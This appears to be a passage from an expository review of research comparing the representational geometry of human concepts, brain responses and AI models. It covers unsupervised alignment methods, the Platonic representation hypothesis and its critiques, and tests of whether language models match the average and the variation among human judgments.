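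The average across people is most reliable for broad distinctions between concrete things. Almost everyone separates animals from vehicles, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues found the division between animate and inanimate things even in monkeys. For finer comparisons between concrete things, the average is a reasonable first guess, but it misses much of what is stable in one person's judgments. It is a poor guide to things with a personal history, such as the objects from people's own lives in Charest's study.

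How people's concepts differ is least certain for abstract words. People differ most on words like "fair" and "appealing", which are also common in instructions to AI systems. But researchers can't tell from disagreement alone whether people fall into groups, differ individually, or answer differently each time. If they fall into groups, a system could identify a user's group with a question or two. If they differ individually, it would have to learn each user's concept separately. If each person's answers just vary, there may be no stable personal concept to learn, and the average could be the best target.

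## Can two minds be matched without shared examples?

All the methods so far need a known correspondence between the two systems, such as shared pictures, a shared film or a list of matching brain regions. Assuming this correspondence settles some questions in advance. For example, if we assume that your experience of a red patch corresponds to mine, we can't find out whether your red is more like my blue.

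Unsupervised alignment drops the assumption and works out which items correspond from the geometry alone.

### Matching two tables of distances

Suppose somebody removes the labels from Person B's dissimilarity matrix and shuffles the items. We still have Person A's labels, and we want to know which of Person B's items is the dog. With four items, we could try all 24 matchings and keep the one where the distances agree best. With 93 items, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ matchings, so we need a shortcut.

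Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport replaces the one-to-one matching with a matching table, Γ. The table has a row for each of Person A's items and a column for each of Person B's, and the entry Γᵢₖ is the share of item i that goes to item k. The method looks for the table with the lowest cost:

minimise Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Γᵢₖ × Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l

D and D′ are the two dissimilarity matrices. If the table matches the dog to item k and the cat to item l, then k and l should be as far apart as the dog and the cat are. Any difference adds to the sum, which covers every pair of distances. For a one-to-one matching, the sum equals the average squared difference between corresponding entries of the two matrices.

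In the four-item example, the correct matching has a mismatch score of 0. Swapping the cat and the car raises the score to 8, because it pairs distances of 2 with distances of 6. Swapping the dog and the cat raises it to just 0.05.

Three wrong matchings also score 0, because the four items form a rectangle, which looks the same after a half turn or a flip across either axis. We could swap dog with cat and car with van, dog with car and cat with van, or dog with van and cat with car, and every distance would still agree. However good the data are, we can't tell from the distances alone which of the four matchings is correct.

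A fifth item, a bicycle, can break the tie. It sits at (−3, 4) in Person A's space, and the quarter turn takes it to (−4, −3) in Person B's. It is 3 from the car, 5 from the van, 6.7 from the dog and 7.8 from the cat. These distances are all different, so now only the correct matching has a mismatch of 0. The next-best matching swaps the dog and the cat and has a mismatch of 0.23.

In practice, researchers add an entropy term to the objective, weighted by a number ε, which favours tables that spread each item over several partners. This makes the problem easier to solve, but a large ε blurs the matching. The solver also improves the table in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a table that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Researchers therefore run it many times from random starting tables and keep the result with the lowest objective value.

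### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tried this on colours. They used ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness, who judged how different the two colours in a pair looked on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair within each group.

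They then asked two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for the same ratings, describing each colour by the hex code that web pages use. For comparison, they calculated the distances between colours in two standard colour models. RGB describes a colour as a mix of red, green and blue light, while distances in LAB are meant to reflect how different two colours look to people.

For each comparison, the researchers ran the solver 500 times and kept the best-scoring table. They used the labels only afterwards, to count how many colours had been matched to themselves. Guessing would match about 1% correctly.

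| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of the distances | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB's correlation, the usual RSA score, is nearly as high as GPT-4's and higher than GPT-3.5's, but almost none of its colours were matched correctly. Two systems can get a high correlation by agreeing on broad groups, such as reds and blues, but matching individual colours requires each one to have a distinguishable position. GPT-3.5 also did better than its few exact matches suggest, because many of its wrong matches were to similar colours.

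However, a low matching rate can exaggerate a difference. Hues form a rough circle, and rotating or flipping a circle barely changes the distances between its points, so one wrong rotation could mismatch nearly every colour. LAB's 4.3% matching rate therefore doesn't mean that it gets most colour similarities wrong.

The study used GPT-4 as of March 2023, so the result tells us little about current models. It did show that a language model could reproduce the fine structure of human colour judgments from text prompts. The researchers could only study the model's ratings, because they had no access to its internal representations. They also compared those ratings with a group average, so the 91.4% match is with the typical person.

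A companion study, *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), compared groups of people with each other. The 93 colours could be matched without labels between groups with typical colour vision, but not between people with typical colour vision and people with colour blindness.

The successful matches are some evidence on Locke's question, but they can't settle it. If colour experience had the rectangle's symmetry, two people could have swapped experiences and still give identical ratings. The matches suggest that human colour space is too asymmetrical for a perfect swap, but they only show that your red has the same place among your colours as mine has among mine. *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023* accepts this and calls matching structure a necessary but insufficient condition for shared experience.

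### Texts that only one model has seen

Both sides of the colour study had the same 93 colours, and the researchers hid only which colour on one side corresponded to which on the other. Matching two systems that have no items in common is harder.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched two models' text embeddings without shared examples. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that some language models produce for whole passages. The method, vec2vec, learns to translate between the two models from a million passages embedded by one and a million different passages embedded by the other.

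It sends each embedding into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Write F₁ for the translation from the first model to the second and F₂ for the way back. Training pushes the translations to meet four conditions:

- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail.
- Translating there and back should return the original, so ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² should be small.
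- An embedding that goes into the shared space and straight back to its own model should also come out unchanged.
- The dot products between passages should stay the same after translation.

A translator can satisfy any one of the conditions and still be wrong. For example, one that swaps the dog and the cat in one direction and swaps them again on the way back satisfies the second condition. For one pair of models, removing either the second condition or the fourth reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

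Vec2vec was tested by translating a passage's embedding and checking whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same passage. It did between 82% and 100% of the time across 20 translation directions among five models. Six of the 20 are weak evidence, because the models were built on the same base network and the untranslated embeddings already matched correctly at least 99% of the time. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never matched correctly, while translated ones did at least 82% of the time.

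Matching without shared examples raises a privacy concern, because companies store embeddings in databases. Someone who stole a database could translate its embeddings into the space of a known model and recover some of the content. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues extracted information from up to 80% of a set of emails this way.

Vec2vec is slow and unstable, and the researchers had to train it several times and keep the best run. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced it with a simpler method that mostly uses tools we have already met:

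1. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and take the centre of each.
2. Match the two sets of centres by comparing their similarities, much as Gromov-Wasserstein matching compares distances. Repeat steps 1 and 2 thirty times, because any single attempt may go wrong.
3. Describe each passage by how similar it is to each centre, and pair it with the average of the 50 passages from the other model whose descriptions are closest.
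4. Fit a rotation to these rough pairs with the Procrustes method.
5. Apply the rotation, find better pairs, fit it again, and repeat.

This works because two collections of passages about similar topics should have similar clusters even if no passage is in both, and 20 centres are much easier to match than thousands of passages. With about 26,000 passages per model, mini-vec2vec was right between 96% and 100% of the time on the same 20 translations. It took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics card. Since a rotation can't change distances, mini-vec2vec's success also shows that the models' geometries were already very similar.

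### Eight brains

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied mini-vec2vec to fMRI data from eight people who had each looked at thousands of everyday photographs, up to three times each. Most of the photographs were seen by only one person, and the researchers did all the fitting on those. For the test, they set aside 515 photographs that all eight people had seen.

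They first compressed each person's activity from about 85,000 voxels to 128 numbers. They trained a separate encoder for each person to give similar numbers whenever that person saw the same photograph again, which keeps the stable part of the response and removes much of the noise. Then, for each pair of people, they looked for a rotation that would align one person's numbers with the other's.

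Some random starts led to poor rotations, so the researchers made ten candidate rotations in each direction for every pair of people and chose the set that was most consistent across groups of three. Going from Ann to Ben and then to Carol should give the same result as going directly from Ann to Carol. This check works without shared photographs but requires at least three people.

In the test, the researchers translated one person's response to a photograph and looked for the closest of the other person's 515 responses.

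| Method | Correct photograph came first |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.2% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein matching of the test responses | 46.5% |
| Rotations fitted to separate photographs | 78% |
| The same rotations, combined into one shared space | 82% |
| Rotations fitted to shared photographs | 88% |

So, at least for these data, most of what hyperalignment achieves with shared examples can also be achieved without them. Shared examples are still far more efficient, because the method in the last row needed at most 485 of them per pair of people. The Gromov-Wasserstein comparison is slightly unfair, since that method had only the 515 test responses.

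The matching depends heavily on the encoders. When the researchers compressed the responses without them, Gromov-Wasserstein matching was right only 1.1% of the time. All eight encoders had the same design and training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues say they haven't separated the encoders' contribution from the brains'. The photographs also came from one collection, so people saw different pictures of the same kinds of things.

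The researchers also tried to map four artificial networks onto the brains, this time with paired images. The best rotation found the right photograph 29% of the time, and the best ridge regression 51%. By this measure, people's visual responses are much closer to each other than to those of any of these networks.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", which would explain why separately trained systems have geometries similar enough to match. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same dog, so good enough models of photographs and of sentences should end up with the same structure.

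Jha and colleagues call their version the strong hypothesis. It adds that researchers can learn the translation between two networks without any paired examples. But it is narrower, because it applies only to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. Vec2vec supports this version. The method did much worse between text models and CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, with accuracy ranging from about zero to 72%.

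The best-known evidence for the original hypothesis compares language models with vision models. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the 10 nearest images according to the vision model and the 10 captions nearest to its own according to the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The average share is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They found that it rises as language models become more capable, even though these models learn only from text.

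Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found that vision models that classify images more accurately also agree more with each other and predict human fMRI responses better. These are correlations across models, so they don't show whether the world, the training data or the task is responsible for the agreement.

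### How much of the agreement is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score as more similar without being more alike. Many similarity scores rise by chance when a network has many units relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. If each model has 30 layers, that is the best of 900 scores, which is more likely to be high by chance than a single score.

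Their correction shuffles the items in one model many times, as in the relabelling test for RSA, and repeats the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, then

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

A score of 0.30 becomes 0.125 if τ is 0.20, and 0 if τ is 0.30.

The correction removed most of the trend in scores that compare the whole geometry. For one common score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

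In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether vision and language models even agree on which items are nearest neighbours. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of images, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. When the researchers increased the set from 1,024 to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

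The score did not fall when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest 10. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that remained after the chance correction may be agreement on broad categories. This makes the two critiques more compatible than they first appear. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer follow the original trend when researchers measure ability with reasoning and knowledge tests.

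*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) partly defends the trend. Across 21 language models, better models agreed more with a vision model when the captions were careful human descriptions. The correlation between agreement and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.66, or 0.59 after the captions were cut to a tenth of their length. With noisy captions from Wikipedia, it was 0.46. The best agreement between vision and language models was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests also used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail.

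Poor captions can also distort comparisons between models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) treats each caption as a noisy measurement of a scene, much as neuroscientists treat one scan as a noisy measurement of a brain. The measured similarity is the true similarity multiplied by one reliability factor for the captions and another for the images. If the true similarity is 0.5, the captions have a reliability of 0.8, and the images have none of this noise (a factor of 1), the measured similarity is 0.4. Before correcting for this noise, a small sentence model agreed with a vision model more than any of the much larger language models did. After the correction, on a set of video clips, it fell behind one family of those larger models.

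Some agreement between vision and language is real, but it is strongest for broad categories. Nobody has shown that it extends to the fine distinctions needed to match individual items without labels.

Some objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different embeddings share structure but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. It argues that events in the world are not representations, so representations can't converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If a network's state occurs for dogs and also for wolves seen at dusk, it might represent dogs, or it might represent dogs-or-wolves-at-dusk. Similarity scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because they only record which patterns occur together.

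### When geometry picks the wrong match

Geometry alone is enough to find the right matching if only one matching fits well, both systems cover the same things in similar proportions, and their geometries agree in enough detail. Colour judgments from people with typical vision meet these conditions, as do embeddings of ordinary English passages from similar models.

When the conditions fail, the method still gives an answer that may look good. Suppose Person B's four items were an apple, a pear, a hammer and a saw, with the same distances between them as before. The best matching would pair the dog with a fruit or a tool, with a mismatch of 0. A low mismatch means that the two patterns of distances are similar, which can happen even if the items are unrelated.

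A small difference between people can also give the wrong matching a lower discrepancy than the right one. In the five-item example, suppose Person B's distances from the bicycle to the dog and to the cat are reversed, to 7.8 and 6.7. The correct matching now has a discrepancy of 0.19, while the one that swaps the dog and the cat has a discrepancy of only 0.03. Running the solver again would not correct the mistake. The same thing happens whether the reversal comes from noise or from Person B really seeing bicycles as more like cats than dogs. In the second case, the method hides a personal difference that we might want to find.

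Vec2vec made this kind of error with medical records. For one pair of models, the share of correct first choices fell from 84% on the kind of text used for training to 1% on medical records. The cosine similarity between translated and true embeddings, a natural measure of success, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82 because the target model gives most texts fairly similar embeddings. A baseline method whose matches were close to random also scored 0.83.

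A few known pairs protect against all of this. In the rectangle, knowing which of Person B's items is the dog rules out three of the four matchings. Known pairs that the researcher leaves out of the fit can also expose a wrong match, as the labels did in the colour study.

Shared examples are easy to get for a person and an AI system, because we can show both the same word or picture. There is little reason to translate between the two without them. Hiding the labels is more useful as a test, because matching 93 colours without labels takes more than the broad categories that can produce a high correlation.

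## How should an AI system be compared with a population of people?

A correlation of 0.7 between an AI system's similarity judgments and a person's is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people's judgments correlate with each other. When researchers compare internal patterns, the score also depends on which maps they allow. In the four-item example, the network that puts the dog next to the car fits Person A perfectly under a linear map but badly under a rotation. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose first finding which kinds of map are needed to match real individuals to each other, then allowing the same kinds for an AI system.

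The inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of maps that predicts one individual's responses from another's as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if the other contains all of its maps and more. For example, the set of rotations is stricter than the set of linear maps.

A one-to-one pairing is too strict to match Person B perfectly to Person A, but a rotation can do it, so the looser linear map isn't needed. The network doesn't pass as another person because matching it to a person would require a looser map than matching two people does.

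### Too strict and too loose

Thobani and colleagues judge a class of maps by two standards. Predictivity is how accurately the maps predict one individual's responses to new items from another's. Specificity is how well they match the same brain area in two individuals while keeping different areas apart. For each area in each individual, the researchers compute

specificity = (b − a) / max(a, b)

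Here a is the average mismatch with the same area in other individuals, and b is the average mismatch with all other areas. Invented numbers illustrate how a class can fail in either direction.

| Class of maps | Mismatch with same area | Mismatch with other areas | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| In between | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Too loose | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

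Under the strict class, even the same area in two brains looks different, while under the loose class everything looks alike. Thobani and colleagues argue against the trade-off many researchers had assumed, in which strict maps are better at telling systems apart and loose maps are better at prediction. Their reason is that a map that can't match the same area in two individuals isn't good at telling areas apart either.

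### Networks, mice and people

Their first test used artificial networks in place of animals. They trained copies of one vision network from different random starts and recorded the copies' responses to 10,000 images. Ridge regression predicted one copy's middle-layer responses from another's only moderately well.

The cause was the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output. Suppose a unit in one copy receives inputs of −2, 0 and 2 for three images, and a unit in another copy receives −4, 0 and 4. These networks used the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which gives outputs of 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 for the first unit and 0.02, 0.69 and 4.02 for the second. A straight line therefore relates the two units' inputs but not their outputs. So the researchers built a map, called the zippering transform, that undoes the activation function, applies a linear map and then applies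 the activation function again.

Zippering predicted the other copy's responses much better than ridge regression did, and it had higher specificity. A far more flexible map, a seven-layer network fitted to a million response patterns, predicted hardly any better than zippering and made the layers harder to tell apart. Soft matching, a method related to one-to-one pairing, had lower predictivity and specificity than zippering.

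The second test used recordings from single neurons across six brain areas in 31 mice. The mice saw 118 visual stimuli, and the responses to each were averaged over 50 trials. Soft matching again predicted worst, ridge regression did substantially better, and an approximate version of zippering did better still. The scores were low overall, partly because 118 stimuli are few for fitting such maps.

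The third test used fMRI responses of seven human visual areas to 1,000 natural images. Ridge regression did best on both standards, with zippering close behind on predictivity. fMRI may be too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. Versions of regression that use only a few voxels at a time did worse.

So the right class seems to depend on the kind of measurement. The three tests compared only a few candidates, so they can show that one is better than another but not that it is the best possible.

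### Mapping from the brain to the model

Researchers usually predict brain responses from a network's units, but not the reverse. If the network is to count as one more individual, brain responses should also predict the activity of its units, as one person's brain responses predict another's.

Suppose one network has two units that copy Person A's voxels, and a second network has the same two plus a third unit. The third unit responds at 3 to the dog and the van and at −3 to the cat and the car, a grouping that Person A's brain doesn't contain. Both networks predict Person A's voxels perfectly, because a regression can give the third unit a weight of zero. In the other direction, Person A's voxels predict all of the first network's units but only two of the second network's three. The third is uncorrelated with both voxels, so the average variance explained is 100% for the first network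 and 67% for the second.

Real models show the same effect. Thobani and colleagues compared vision networks trained with different amounts of pressure to arrange their units in a brain-like layout. Ridge regression barely distinguished the networks when it predicted human fMRI data from them, but it separated them strongly when it predicted the networks from the fMRI data, favouring those trained with moderate pressure. Earlier work had found that one of these networks best predicted the actual layout of visual cortex, which suggests that the reverse direction detects a real difference between the networks.

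*Reverse Predictivity* (2025) used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. It found a marked asymmetry between the two directions in networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two directions in one score that penalises asymmetry.

Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse direction has a weakness, because experiments record only some of the neurons. If we had recorded only Person A's first voxel, the first network's second unit would seem to have no counterpart in Person A's brain, although it exactly copies the voxel we missed. Comparing the result with how well the same recordings predict another person's responses should correct for some of this, because the missing voxels lower that score too.

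The simulated networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Brains differ in many other ways, so the class that suits these networks may not suit a real population.

### The case for stricter methods

Soft matching is a form of optimal transport, so a unit can have several partners. If one system has two units and the other has four, each of the two covers two units' worth of the four. Formally, it chooses a table of weights T to

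maximise Σ Tᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in one system and unit j in the other, and every unit within a system has the same total weight.

De Varda and colleagues found that single units in language models carry some meaning of their own. A linear map ignores this, which is one argument for soft matching. Thobani and colleagues accept this point and suggest that the true class of maps may lie between the two, with a linear map that can mix some groups of units but not others.

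A second argument for strict methods is that some of them give a true distance, so if Ann is close to Ben and Ben is close to a network, Ann can't be far from the network. This lets a researcher put people and AI systems on one map and see whether a system lies among the people. Averaging the regression scores from the two directions makes the comparison symmetrical but doesn't guarantee a true distance.

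Concepts give a further reason to want something stricter than regression, because regression can miss differences in which items a system treats as alike. Linear maps fit Person A and the network that puts the dog next to the car perfectly in both directions, so testing the reverse direction doesn't reveal the difference. Specificity, as Thobani and colleagues measure it, is how well a class of maps distinguishes brain areas, and a class can do that well while still missing this difference. Allowing only rotations would reveal it. Thobani and colleagues' definition would also favour rotations if they mapped people onto each other as well as ridge regression does.

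### One more person

When an AI system and a person rate the same pairs of words, their ratings are directly comparable without a map. The standard is still that the system should differ from people about as much as people differ from each other.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal test for both brain data and behaviour. The researcher chooses a distance measure, then uses it to compare each pair of individuals and to compare the model with each individual. The model passes if a statistical test can't tell the two sets of distances apart and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. Feather and colleagues report that models already reach about 90% of the agreement between individuals on some common vision benchmarks, but fall far short in a frontal area of the monkey brain.

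The test is easy to pass with little data, because a small study may miss a real difference. The standard version also doesn't measure variety. For some models, Feather and colleagues suggest a stricter version, which also requires separate copies of the model to vary as much as individuals do.

A little algebra shows why the average and the spread need separate checks. Let V be people's average squared distance from their own average. Suppose we ask an AI system to play many different people, and let v be the same quantity for its answers. Let d be the distance between the two averages. The average squared distances are then

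- between two people: 2V
- between a person and a simulated person: V + v + d²
- between two simulated people: 2v

With V = 8, very different systems can get the same score.

| System | v | d² | Two people | Person and system | Two simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic population | 8 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One fixed answer, as unusual as a typical person's | 0 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
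| Too uniform and off-centre | 2 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| The average person, every time | 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The first three rows all pass if we look only at the distance between people and the system. The last one is closer to people than they are to each other. That is best for an assistant that knows nothing about its user, because no other fixed answer is closer to people overall, but it's useless for a researcher who wants simulated survey respondents.

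### Eight people and GPT-4o

Ogg and colleagues ran this kind of test on the 2,211 word pairs that eight people had rated. They gave each language model 24 identities, such as "Ms. Olson", and had it rate every pair once in each order under each identity. GPT-4o's average ratings correlated at 0.74 with the eight people's average ratings. Correlations between two individual people ranged from 0.363 to 0.654, with a median of 0.504.

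An average of people's ratings contains less noise and fewer personal quirks than one person's ratings, so anyone's ratings correlate better with the average. The figures of 0.74 and 0.504 therefore don't show that GPT-4o agrees with people better than people agree with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.418 with single raters, while the same answers had a correlation of 0.519 with the mean of three raters.

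We can estimate what a ninth person would have scored. If any two people correlate at r, a new person's expected correlation with the average of n others is

r / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.504 and n = 8, a typical ninth person would score about 0.67. By the same reasoning, a system that perfectly matched the average of a very large group would score about 0.94. These figures are rough, because some pairs of people agreed much more than others. But they suggest that GPT-4o came closer to the group than a typical ninth person would have, though it still fell some way short of matching the average of a very large group.

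It also matched individuals reasonably well. The smaller GPT-4o-mini produced the best match between one simulated participant and one person, at 0.633. For many models, simulated participants agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

GPT-4o failed to match the variation among people. Its 24 simulated participants gave ratings far more alike than those of the eight people. The models that came closer to human levels of disagreement, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemma-7b, were also further from the human average. When Ogg and colleagues plotted the human and simulated participants on one map, most models formed their own clusters outside the human one.

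Eight people are too few to show how much people in general vary. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

### Newer models and the average person

Later studies mostly confirm that models can match the average well. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models that process both images and text to rate the similarity of every pair of 360 rock photographs, 64,620 pairs in all. They turned each model's ratings into a map and used it to predict how people in another experiment had sorted rocks into types. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's choices better than a map built from human ratings did. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map was noisy, and Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models captured a "denoised" version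 of it. We would expect this from a system near the average person.

The match between people and language models is weaker for some kinds of meaning. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 people and five models, up to GPT-4.1, to rate 766 words from spoken stories on ten dimensions. They also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners. Both the human and the model ratings helped explain how the listeners' activity followed the storyteller's. The models' ratings differed most from people's on animacy, emotion and how social a word is.

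In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to ratings of 240 sentences, including jokes, idioms and Gen Z slang. They split their 211 participants into two groups, and the groups generally agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people. However, this level of agreement is hard to match because each group's rating of a sentence averages roughly 14 people, given that each person rated about 32 sentences. A single person would probably have fallen short of it too.

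Studies have found mixed effects of model size on similarity to people. Hong and colleagues found that larger models came closer to people, but their models also differed in age and maker. Bollepally and colleagues found little effect of size across three generations of Google's Gemma models, from 9 to 31 billion parameters. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with the map of objects built from the THINGS odd-one-out choices. Size mattered little, but models trained to follow instructions matched the map better. The map pools many people's choices, so it can't show whether any of these models resembles an individual.

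### Who owns the sword?

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured all three kinds of agreement for the concept of ownership. They gave 42 short stories to 108 people in China and 24 language models. In each story, several people have a claim to the same thing. In one story, for example, a person forges a sword from someone else's iron. Each respondent divided 100 points between the claimants. If one respondent splits the points 70/30 and another splits them 50/50, one of them would have to move 20 points to match the other, so their similarity is 0.8.

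| Who is compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.700 |
| A person and a model | 0.698 |
| Two models | 0.829 |

Judged by the first two numbers, a model looks like one more person. But the third shows that the models, which came from several developers, agreed with each other far more than people did. Along the main dimensions on which people differed, the models' variance was only 32.6% of the human variance. This is the "too uniform and off-centre" case from the earlier table. If the models had clustered around the human average, they would have been closer to people than people are to each other. Xiao and colleagues confirmed that the models' average differs from the human average.

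People split into distinct camps in 14 of the 42 stories, and models in only 5. In the story about the sword, one camp of people gave its maker around 14 points and the other around 70, while the models gave 70. When a couple disputed a shared tent, one camp gave the original buyer 51 points and the other gave all 100, while the models gave 70, which matched neither camp.

The value of the materials also affected the models' answers less than people's. When the story changed from a woven grass rabbit to a gold necklace, people cut the maker's share by 43 points and the models cut it by 21. So a model's answers can match people's on one story and differ on the next, even when both stories involve the same kind of claim.

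These are the models' default answers. Xiao and colleagues didn't ask the models to take different people's points of view, and doing so might have brought back some of the missing camps.

### Asking a model to be somebody else

The simplest way to get more variety in a model's answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that at a temperature of 1.0, a model still gave the highest possible rating in every trial with the word "only". Even when repeated runs differ, they are more like repeated answers from one person than single answers from many people.

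Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, developed a way to tell whether people have different concepts or merely answer at random. People picked the colour they most associated with a word, and later picked again. If everyone had the same concept and merely answered at random, two people's picks would differ no more than one person's two picks. But picks differed more between people than between one person's two attempts. None of the models tested showed this pattern to the same degree, whether the researchers raised the temperature or gave the model a persona, such as a person of a certain age, occupation and home town. Putting irrelevant or scrambled sentences before the question increased the measured variety more than describing a person did.

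Murthy and colleagues also asked which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. Two simulated people disagreed at least as often as two real people, but the simulated people's answers rarely fell into groups that shared a concept, so most of their disagreement was noise. Models trained further on human or AI preferences generally showed less variety than their counterparts without that training. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024.

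The problem has persisted in newer open models. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) studied political preferences, which aren't quite concepts, using a method close to those used on brains. They gave versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 the profiles of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults, and asked the models to choose between the same policy proposals that each person had chosen between. They built maps of people and proposals from these choices. They then used the Procrustes method to align each model's proposals with the human ones, and applied the same transformation to its simulated people.

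In the main comparisons, the simulated people's variance was between 0.4% and 10.5% of the real people's. It stayed below the human level in all 270 further fits from different random starts, and changing the temperature didn't restore it. For one model, the researchers also spelled out that the ends of the left–right scale meant extreme left and extreme right. This changed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the model's choices and made its political divisions more like the real ones, but the simulated people remained bunched together, and in Chile they became even more alike.

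The profiles also gave the models little information about each person. In the main Chilean experiment, the models matched the real person's choice between 51% and 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a smaller set of choices reserved for testing, always picking the more popular proposal was right 68% of the time.

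## Does a high alignment score show that a concept is shared?

An AI system can match people as closely as they match each other and still not share their concept. Suppose it rates the similarity of "dog", "cat", "car" and "van" as you do. It may still separate animals from vehicles by a different feature from the one you use, or represent the difference without using it when it acts. It may also match you on these concepts but not on others, such as harm and consent.

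### Features that go together

Suppose one system groups things by whether they are alive, and another by whether they are furry. The distance between two items is 0 if a system groups them together and 1 if it doesn't. For a dog, a cat, a car and a van, the two systems have identical distances, so their RSA score is 1. If a frog replaces the cat and a teddy bear replaces the car, the first system groups the dog with the frog but the second groups it with the teddy bear, and the score drops to −0.5.

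Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built networks with this problem. They took photographs from ten categories and changed one pixel in each, at a position that identified the category. They chose the positions to imitate a normally trained network, so if that network represented cats as close to dogs, they put the cat pixel close to the dog pixel.

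A second network, trained on the altered photographs, learned to rely on the pixel. It classified new photographs perfectly when they had the pixel and hardly better than chance when they didn't. But on photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. When the researchers placed the pixels without regard to the normal network's distances, the score was much lower.

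They got a similar result with human brain data, without fitting the positions to anyone's brain. They put the pixels for animate things close together, and the pixels for faces even closer. On the 92 pictures from the 2008 study of people and monkeys, the resulting network matched human IT cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. Real features can follow the same pattern of similarities. A dog resembles a cat more than it resembles a ship in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses only texture could have a high alignment score with one that uses only shape.

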